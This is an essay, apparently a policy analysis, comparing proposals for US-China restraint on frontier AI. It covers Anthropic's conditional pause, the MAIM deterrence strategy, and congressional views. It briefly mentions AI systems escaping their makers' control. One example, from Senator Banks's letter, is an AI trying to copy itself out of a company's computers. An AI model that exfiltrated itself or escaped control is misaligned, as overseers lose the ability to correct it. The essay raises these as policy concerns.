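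The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the waiting period absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

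At the doubling rate Anthropic reported in June, the six-week delay means giving up an increase of roughly a quarter in the length of the tasks its models can handle. A company near the front can accept that without any promise from China, and Amodei has not offered to give up much more without one.

He wrote on X on December 6 that Anthropic and the American industry should join a verified global pause but should not stop alone. He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". His estimate seems to have changed little since January, but he now thinks the attempt is worth making.

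Amodei considered a looser global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would hold China back by tightening their security and restricting exports. China would also limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. According to 정's Korean report, *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (2026), the democracies' measures include chip controls, better security at laboratories and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei also called for international talks on limiting military uses of AI, such as biological weapons. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted a pause agreement would last.

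A slowdown of this kind would need no treaty or inspectors, because each government would be acting for its own reasons. It would also be easy to reverse. If Beijing decided it had learned to keep AI from threatening the Party, it could speed up again without breaking any agreement or telling anyone.

Press accounts differ on what Amodei expected each option to achieve. The Express Tribune reports that he thought a global pause would give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. 정 attributes the same gain to the looser package of measures. If chip controls and Chinese self-restraint could give researchers as much time as a pause, Americans would have little reason to bargain hard for one.

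### Whether the texts are consistent

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the January essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before. Amodei's claim in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable is harder to reconcile with the statements that followed in June and December.

These positions can be read as consistent if Amodei has a steady order of preference. On this reading, he would most like a pause that everyone observes and can verify. Failing that, he wants democracies to be far enough ahead to be careful. He likes a close race less, and he thinks the worst outcome would be for democracies to stop while China continued. In January he rejected a general slowdown largely because nobody could enforce one, and in June Anthropic said what it would do if a slowdown could be enforced. In the meantime, he recommends the coalition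 and the chip controls. He has wanted more time throughout, telling the Davos audience that he would prefer the slower forecast.

However, enforcement was only one of his reasons in January. He also said that the recipe for powerful AI was simple and that the money at stake made restraint of any kind very difficult. Inspections at the leading laboratories would not change either, and a long enough pause would have to cover companies that are far from the frontier today.

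The two plans also have different goals. The coalition is meant to give democracies a durable advantage over the Communist Party, while a pause on equal terms would leave the Party's position unchanged. The plans are compatible if the pause is a short interruption in a longer contest, which is how Amodei seems to see it when he talks about gaining a year or two. But China would then be joining a pause with a rival that planned to resume the race with a lead. Chinese negotiators would surely ask what happens when the pause ends, and perhaps whether the chip controls would stay in place during it.

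Amodei admits that his emphasis changed. In January he hoped for a slight moderation of the pace, and by September he was writing that it must slow. He had said in January that stronger evidence might justify stronger measures, so this looks more like an update than a contradiction. But he and Anthropic have not put equal effort into the two plans. In June Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing models and on lost jobs, and Amodei endorsed particular bills on chip exports. The company offered research and a series of conversations in support of a pause.

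### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the entente strategy would defeat its own purpose. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed" and says it goes against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical views. He reports that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

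He objects that the strategy leads to a race nobody controls. A coalition that builds quickly to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and nobody in a hurry has time to learn how to control systems smarter than their makers. If one side builds such systems first with that problem still unsolved, the AI would win rather than the side that built it. That side's military superiority would be worthless because it could not command the systems it relied on.

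The strength of this argument depends on how likely a loss of control is. Amodei denies that AI systems will inevitably turn against people, and he does not think theoretical arguments show that they probably will, though he calls it a real risk. He is also very afraid of a dictatorship armed with AI. To take invented figures, if whoever built powerful AI first had a 90 percent chance of losing control of it, coming first would be hardly better than coming second, and Tegmark would be right. If the chance were 5 percent, and another year of work would halve it, a lead that allowed the extra year would be well worth having. Nobody knows the real figures.

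Amodei's buffer is a fairly good answer to the desperate race that Tegmark describes, because the democracies can go more slowly without losing if chip controls hold China back. Stopping unilaterally would not end the race, and might leave it to a government that Amodei trusts less.

This answer works only if the democracies use the buffer for safety, but competition pushes American companies to use it for better products. Amodei relied on legislation to prevent this, yet he conceded in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both the export controls and the regulation that Anthropic wanted. He granted part of Tegmark's case when he called for a slower pace in September, because by then the United States was moving too fast for its own safety even though China was still behind.

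### The charge of commercial interest

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for the option of a pause while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing, saying that the company had reportedly made a confidential filing for the offering only days earlier. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

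One suspicion is that the warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Another is that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation hold back Chinese companies, and a pause that kept every laboratory at its current level would leave Anthropic near the top.

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators, and says it has tried to put "prudence over profit". A real pause would be expensive for Anthropic, because investors who value a company at $1 trillion are paying for growth. In January, Amodei also listed AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and said their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very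 sincere beliefs" in the June report. That seems a reasonable judgment, though nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much of the report is marketing and how much is sincere.

Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during a year in which it had publicly disagreed with government policy. He meant that a company can speak up without hurting its business, but a critic could use the same figure to argue that speaking up appears to be good for business.

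The most relevant suspicion about Anthropic's condition for accepting a pause is that the company gives up nothing by stating it. Anthropic would have to act only after China had joined and a working inspection system existed, and its chief executive thinks China is very unlikely to join. The statement still has some value, because if every leading laboratory made the same one, governments could negotiate knowing that their own companies had already accepted the idea in public. Anthropic could also make its position more believable by accepting some burden now, either by letting outsiders test inspection methods in its data centers or by publishing what evidence from China would satisfy it. *When AI builds itself* gives no budget or deadline for the company's work on verification.

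### What China would have to do

Amodei has described two ways for China to reach an agreement with the United States on AI. Unlike Aschenbrenner's deal, either could in principle happen before anyone had won the race. China could also bring the pause closer by its own conduct, without permanently accepting second place or changing how it governs. But China would still not know what evidence would be enough, or whether the American government would agree, since Amodei speaks only for Anthropic.

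| Question | Joining the coalition | Joining a verified pause |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | China gives up competing with democracies (the 2024 version), or meets the coalition's standards, including safeguards against AI-powered repression (the June 2026 version) | Leading laboratories in several countries, including China, stop under the same conditions |
| What evidence would show it? | None named | Each laboratory can verify that the others have stopped; Anthropic sets no standard of certainty |
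| Who decides? | Presumably the coalition's members | Left open, though Anthropic says that a credible pause must name an adjudicator |
| By when? | No date, but Amodei expects chip controls to hold China back for only a few years | No date, but Anthropic says that the world does not have decades |
| What would the speaker then do? | Amodei would have the democracies share chips and other benefits with China | Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause, and Amodei says that it and the US industry should join |

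## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence before agreement

Amodei's pause and Aschenbrenner's deal both require China's agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers could hold one another back before reaching any agreement. They expect that if one country tried to build superintelligence alone, others would sabotage the project, and that governments aware of this would be reluctant to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

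The paper is partly an answer to plans like Aschenbrenner's. In an interview with the legal site Lawfare that month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described an earlier proposal for the United States to widen its lead, build superintelligence in a new Manhattan Project and then tell other countries what to do. He thought the race had become too close for anyone to count on a large lead. He also thought such a project could not stay secret, because satellites would spot the data centers and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

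### The three parts of the strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies deterrence to great powers. For terrorists, whom nobody can reliably deter, it proposes nonproliferation, which covers its rules on chips, trained models and malicious use. Hendrycks distinguishes this from keeping chips away from powerful states, which he considers worth thinking about but mostly leaves aside. The United States benefits if Russia keeps track of its uranium and plutonium, and he thinks great powers likewise benefit if the others keep track of their chips.

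The remaining part is competitiveness. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make more advanced chips at home, in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and bring AI carefully into its armed forces. It also recommends laws to govern AI agents and policies to soften the effects of rapid automation. Hendrycks expects the rivalry with China to continue in robotics, chips and drones. He wants the United States to compete hard in all of these, but not for sole possession of superintelligence, the prize that matters most to Aschenbrenner.

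### From fear to restraint

The argument for MAIM starts from what a government would fear if a rival were about to build superintelligence. If the rival alone had it, it might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and could then do as it liked. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure the government much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Khoja (2025) say that Russia would take no comfort from such promises by the US. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, including the rival's allies. The government therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control.

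*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the danger would become acute when a country began an intelligence recursion, its term for recursive self-improvement. Wildeford is skeptical of the deterrence scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two countries' AI was probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a far larger one.

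Rivals also have to be able to interfere. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide or put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and few suppliers make the best equipment. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes interference ranging from covert operations that spoil training to physical damage. A government that expects interference has less reason to begin, and if every government expects it, all of them hold back. The paper says the world is already approaching this situation, which it calls potentially stable.

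In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States leads in AI. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is then about 25 percent.

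These are one analyst's guesses, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result to 51 percent. But Delaney's 25 percent also includes cases in which China has to carry out attacks before the United States gives way, so the chance that the threat alone would be enough must be lower.

James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power weaken MAIM less than Aschenbrenner's plan, because MAIM requires only that leaders believe a rival could dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that no state can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. It is less clear that China's leaders believe a rival could dominate them. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing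 where the world might be later. *Qiushi*'s warning in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival suggests that some in Beijing at least fear losing control of it.

### Why the authors reject a moratorium

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares four approaches. Governments could leave AI companies alone, agree to a moratorium, try to win a monopoly on superintelligence, or follow the paper's own "multipolar" plan. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which countries stop immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability. It argues that armed forces are unlikely to give up such abilities or trust an unverified treaty, and that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. A pause by companies alone would not change what governments want from AI.

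These objections don't apply to a moratorium that governments could verify and enforce. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, called for one in 2023. He proposed an international agreement to stop frontier development, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Both his plan and MAIM assume that AI will reach a recognizable stage at which outsiders can still intervene. They differ mainly in who authorizes the force. Yudkowsky would give that right to treaty members, while under MAIM each government would take it for itself.

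Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. For detection, they suggest inspecting data centers and checking where chips are. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a project was complying, so that no secrets leaked. A country could use its ability to sabotage a rival's project as leverage to get inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will hurry to build such a system for its own sake, but a country whose data centers are at risk has a good reason to show what it is doing in them. On this view, threats would lead first to transparency and then perhaps to an enforceable agreement.

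The argument is mainly that restraint can begin without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". The second clause implies something like a condition for accepting limits, since it describes the kind of agreement they would consider workable, but describing such an agreement does not commit them to supporting it.

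In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said he expected states to prevent superintelligence unless someone built it "under more agreeable conditions", with clear benefit sharing or "something more multilateral", which he placed much later. Amodei and Aschenbrenner say what must happen before the United States accepts a limit, whereas Hendrycks starts from restraint and sets a condition for going ahead. That should suit China better, although he did not say how large China's share would have to be or who would have to approve.

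### Seeing a rival's progress

Deterrence works only if governments can tell what their rivals are building, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, he argues that chips and data centers are the easiest things to count but poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies spend. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

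Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and fail to act in time. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier AI, many of them spread over several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Governments could also spread false information to make their AI look less advanced than it is. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's advances.

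False alarms would be a particular problem because MAIM has to last. As an invented example, suppose that an intelligence agency has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly concluding that a rival has begun a recursion. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 percent. If better access cut the monthly figure to 0.2 percent, the five-year risk would fall to about 11 percent. An error rate that seems tolerable in any one month may therefore be too high over the whole standoff.

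Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce them. It is fair not to blame MAIM for these dangers, but the reply does not show that governments will see well enough for the threat to work. The remedies it relies on, transparency and verification, do not yet exist between the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to react. That time helps only if the rival notices that the recursion has started.

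### Where the line is

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, but AI improves gradually. Delaney points out that the United States could keep adding a little computing power and training slightly larger models, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and unevenly, with great ability in some fields and little in others.

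Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does name a line. Rivals would clearly be justified in stopping a huge fleet of AIs from designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They add that deterrence can work even if the line is somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks could make the line for AI clearer over time, and if they failed, minor sabotage would show a government that it had gone too far.

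The power grid is an easier case, though, because every government knows whether it has attacked one. A laboratory can move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them in the course of ordinary work. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code when the company said a recursion had not begun. If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, Claude will go from doing half of Anthropic's research to nearly all of it within five months in 2027. Chinese intelligence would have that long to decide when assistance had become a recursion, and even Anthropic's own staff might disagree about it.

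### Whether sabotage would lead to war

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the best-known case against MAIM in a joint commentary. As Mazarr retells it, the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would also rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. If both governments adopted the doctrine anyway, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

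Hendrycks and Khoja quote another argument from the same commentary, that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose a government values winning at 100 points and having no program at zero, and sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten. If the government would lose only the program, racing is worth 10 points on average, so it races. If sabotage would also leave it with wasted data centers and a military crisis, a further loss of 20 points, racing is worth minus 8 on average and the government stops. Unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed, deterrence depends on harm beyond the loss of the program, and the larger that harm is, the more likely the victim is to retaliate.

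In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps announced in advance, so that a dispute would start small. Even a government determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions before anyone did anything irreversible. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", and he wanted data centers built away from cities to limit any damage.

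The escalation ladder works only while its lower steps, hacking and other sabotage, remain effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to deterrence as a form of mutual slowdown, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. It supports guarding models against terrorists, but considers protection against a superpower less urgent and very hard to achieve.

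Mazarr instead wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, so that nobody could gain by striking first, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience and say explicitly that their strategy does not try to restrict the pace of progress. These plans might make war less likely than MAIM would, but they would leave both countries free to build superintelligence, so they would offer little to someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control it.

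### The nuclear parallel

MAD worked because neither side could escape retaliation, so neither had a reason to strike first. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War by making a first strike the ordinary means of enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that retaliation would be as reliable as under MAD, or that a victim could always identify the attacker.

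Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede that MAIM differs from MAD. They call the comparison a teaching device and say that MAIM is about preemption, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It doesn't need retaliation, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because expecting sabotage is enough to discourage a project. MAD has a long record of preventing nuclear war, but they aim for MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

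This answers the complaint about retaliation, but Iran is an awkward precedent. The United States is far stronger than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. China could respond to an American attack in kind or with nuclear weapons. If preemption against Iran has needed repeated American effort, it would presumably be harder and more dangerous between equals.

### What deterrence shares with a treaty

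Preemption also requires governments to know more than retaliation did. Under MAD, a government had to recognize an attack under way, but under MAIM it has to recognize a project that will become dangerous later and distinguish it from a data center running AI services for customers. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face much the same task.

A hawk who rejects an AI treaty because China would cheat undetected can't then rely on MAIM for deterrence. If American intelligence could not tell that China was secretly training a forbidden model during a pause, it could not reliably tell when to sabotage that model either.

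Deterrence and a treaty do not require exactly the same information. Enforcing a treaty that stopped development early would require catching fairly small violations, while MAIM requires catching only a very large project close to a recursion. Under MAIM, each government can also act on its own suspicions, without persuading a joint commission or showing the other side its evidence. Deterrence might therefore work with detection alone in cases where a treaty would require verification.

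But spying gives an innocent country no way to clear itself. If American officials wrongly suspected a Chinese data center, China's denial would not reassure them, because a guilty government would deny it too. Inspections would help, so a country that is keeping within the limits has reason to want them. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. He thinks the survival of any such standoff depends "crucially on verification", because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first. MAIM could therefore start without a treaty, but to last it would need much of the same verification that a treaty needs.

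### Since the paper

Hendrycks has led the defense of MAIM. Schmidt and Wang did not sign his September 2025 essay with Khoja, so its account of how deterrence could lead to treaties is his and not necessarily theirs. Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to lead work on superintelligence at Meta.

The two governments have agreed to a dialogue in which they could discuss red lines, as the paper recommended. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that the dialogue would meet by November. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the news for the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. To discuss red lines, each country would have to tell the other which AI projects it was prepared to attack.

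### The five questions

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives different conditions for restraint that comes from deterrence and restraint that comes from a negotiated halt. China could help bring about deterrence on its own, without meeting any American demand, by being able to threaten American AI projects. Most hawks would see that threat as a reason to protect the projects better.

| Question | Restraint through deterrence | A negotiated halt |
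|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | Rival powers are able and willing to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone | States can detect violations and stop them |
| What evidence would show it? | Signs that AI is designing its successors without people; the authors give no measure | Inspections and other transparency measures; the authors set no standard of certainty |
| Who decides? | Each government for itself | Not stated |
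| By when? | No date, though Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold for "some years" | No date; it would probably come after deterrence had made states more open |
| What would the speakers then do? | They would have states hold back; Hendrycks leaves room for a later project with shared benefits | They describe such an agreement as enforceable but do not promise to support it |

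## China hawks in Congress and the 2026 talks with Beijing

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Hendrycks can only recommend an agreement with China, but Congress has some power to make one. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and both chambers pass the laws and budgets that an agreement would rely on. The China hawks in Congress also had talks to respond to in 2026, when President Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November and discussed AI each time.

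Several prominent hawks focused on keeping American chips and models from China, so it is unclear what agreement they would accept. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, rejected arms control for AI but gave an explicit test for what the United States should discuss with Beijing. Seventeen Democratic senators wanted a formal agreement that both countries could verify and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

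### Chips and theft

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A few months later, "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that rivals would sabotage such a project.

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, whose title ended with "American Dominance". Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Banks said no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026) reported that much of the discussion was about whether export controls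 were strong enough. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that millions more American chips were going to China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told her that policymakers should be "very worried". He urged Congress to pass the bipartisan OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security bills.

The senators did disagree about how to win. Several Republicans thought that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors.

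John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has also focused on chips and the theft of AI models. On April 16 he called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat" and cited a $2.5 billion case the Justice Department had announced in March, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026). A week later he backed the White House when it accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, as the committee reported in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). In a June 2 statement on the committee's website, he said that winning the race required strictly enforced export controls and promoted his SCALE Act, a bill to set a clear standard for them.

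Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, backed a resolution to deny China the most advanced American chips and models. The resolution calls China's lack of computing power "the main impediment to its progress", according to techyes.

A member of Congress who believes China cannot catch up without American chips could either oppose or support an agreement to limit AI. The member could oppose it because the United States may be able to win outright, and a limit would give up that chance. The member could also support it, because a shortage of chips could give Beijing a reason to bargain, and Washington could offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections.

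Moolenaar told a conference held by the research company Kharon that the Chinese Communist Party's leaders "respond only to strength in negotiations". He also said of a one-year commitment in a trade deal that China often fails to live up to its commitments. Neither remark was about AI, but if both apply to it, chip controls would be good preparation for talks, and any promise from China would be worth little unless Americans could check it. A hawk who believed both might accept a verified agreement, but these remarks don't establish that Moolenaar would.

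Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was asked more directly at a CNAS event in May how the United States should approach AI talks with China. According to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China* (2026), he replied that the United States refuses to sell some countries the defense company Lockheed's technology "because we want to be ahead", and that he looked at AI "in the exact same way".

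Mast was discussing what the United States should export, not what agreements it should sign. But he also said he did not want those countries to be on a par with the United States "militarily, or any other way". Someone who objects to parity itself would oppose any limit that let China catch up, even if inspectors could prove that China was complying. Mast might still accept a pause that kept the gap the same.

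### Banks's test

Banks set out his position on May 13, 2026, the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and four other senior officials. He wrote it in response to Anthropic's Mythos model. His office published it in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

In the letter, Banks says it is unresolved whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control. He notes that the leading American companies believe superintelligence could pose risks that present science cannot address. He asks which incidents companies should have to report to the government, and gives the examples of China stealing a model and an AI system trying to copy itself out of a company's computers. He rejects both a laissez-faire policy and rules so heavy that they would give China the lead.

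He thought it "wholly appropriate" for Trump's officials to discuss AI in Beijing, but naive to seek a "grand bargain" or an equivalent of arms control. He said the Chinese Communist Party has a long history of deceiving others and breaking its international commitments, and that compliance would be harder to monitor for AI than for nuclear weapons. He added that America's adversaries had often violated the nuclear agreements anyway.

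Instead he recommended "a simple test". If a policy would serve America's security interests even if the United States adopted it alone and China might cheat, American officials should talk to China about doing the same. Under this rule the United States promises only what it would have done anyway, so it can't lose much by trusting China.

The table applies the test to three policies. Its figures are invented and measure the benefit to the United States compared with doing nothing.

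| Policy | If China does the same | If China cheats | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the files that contain trained models | +6 | +5 | Yes |
| Make AI companies report dangerous incidents | +4 | +3 | Yes |
| Pause frontier training for twelve months | +20 | −30 | No |

The pause fails even though it would do the most good if both countries kept it. If American officials thought China had a 10 percent chance of cheating successfully, the pause would be worth 15 points on average, more than twice as much as either policy that passes. It would be worth trying as long as that chance stayed below 40 percent.

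Verification is meant to lower the chance of successful cheating, but Banks's test does not take this into account. If inspections cut that chance from 50 percent to 1 percent, the pause would go from a bad bet to a very good one, but it would still fail the test because the United States would still not want to pause alone. Most arms limits would also fail, since a country normally accepts them because its rival does too.

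Banks could defend this as prudence. Estimates of cheating are guesses, and officials who want a deal will tend to guess low. If one side could gain a permanent advantage by cheating, even a small error might be disastrous. A rule that ignores the estimates protects a president against wishful thinking, but it would also prevent some agreements that would have worked.

The letter's wording allows a slightly looser reading. Banks says that a policy is worth raising with China if it passes the test, but he doesn't strictly say that it must pass. He also words the test in two ways, first supposing that China "may cheat" and later, in a list of questions for the administration, that "they would cheat". A policy could be worthwhile despite some risk of cheating but not if cheating were certain. Still, the strict reading fits the letter better, because Banks introduces the test as a guide to the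 "limited areas" where talks make sense, right after rejecting arms control, and both versions concern policies that the United States would adopt unilaterally.

Better inspections would also answer some of his objections to arms control more easily than others. If governments learned to monitor AI as well as they monitor missiles, he could no longer object that AI is harder to monitor. But he thinks countries frequently violated even the nuclear agreements, so he would presumably want something better than nuclear inspections, though he doesn't say how much better.

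Banks is clearest about the point that matters most to the other hawks, when an AI system outperforms people at making breakthroughs in AI and building more powerful successors. He calls this the most meaningful threshold anyone has yet described and writes that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC." Anthropic wants the world to have the option to pause around this point, and Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would be justified in stopping a project that had reached it.

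In principle, though, Banks's own test could justify stopping there. Suppose evaluations showed that a laboratory's next model would very probably escape its makers' control. Releasing it would harm the United States whatever China did, so holding it back would be in the national interest. The United States could then ask China to hold back similar models. If the danger were merely possible, officials would have to weigh it against the harm of coming second, and Banks does not say how likely a loss of control would have to be to justify holding a model back.

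### Seventeen senators and a mutual pause

On September 23, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi at the White House, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 Democratic colleagues sent Trump a letter. They asked him to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted the talks to cover human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) says they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as part of an effort to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harmful uses.

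Banks had treated the difficulty of monitoring AI as a reason to avoid arms control, but Van Hollen's group saw it as a problem for negotiators to work on. The group pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their differences, had reached nuclear agreements that included ways to check compliance, and it called for a similar commitment to detailed technical work on AI.

The senators said China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but they were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They also considered American safeguards insufficient and did not want Congress to wait for China before strengthening them.

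That last point gives the Democrats some common ground with Banks. If the United States should test its advanced models before release regardless of what China does, then pre-release testing meets his standard, and a senator from either camp could support asking China to do the same. They disagree about the pause, which the Democrats raised only as a step both countries would take.

The senators' proposal for a pause was less developed than Anthropic's. They asked Trump to consider a pause, which commits neither him nor them to one. They left the negotiators to work out how long it might last and what evidence would show that China had stopped.

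On September 18, a group of House members, including Democrats Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, called for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called for a "comprehensive" treaty and cited Reagan and Gorbachev as a precedent, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

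Many of these Democrats may not be national-competition hawks. Van Hollen's group said that protecting American leadership in AI would require international cooperation, but someone can want the US to lead without judging every agreement by its effect on that lead. Warren comes closest to combining a hawk's concern about China with support for cooperation. She objected to the flow of chips to China in June and signed Van Hollen's letter in September. A photo in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows her on the day of the letter with Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, at a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi. Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

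Warren's example shows that someone can want both tight chip controls and a negotiated limit, but not that many senators do. A formal treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and the 17 who signed were all Democrats.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to begin talks between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that these would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Coons and Van Hollen, criticized the summit in the *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, published by Senator Jeff Merkley's office. They said that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had advanced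 no objective that mattered to Americans.

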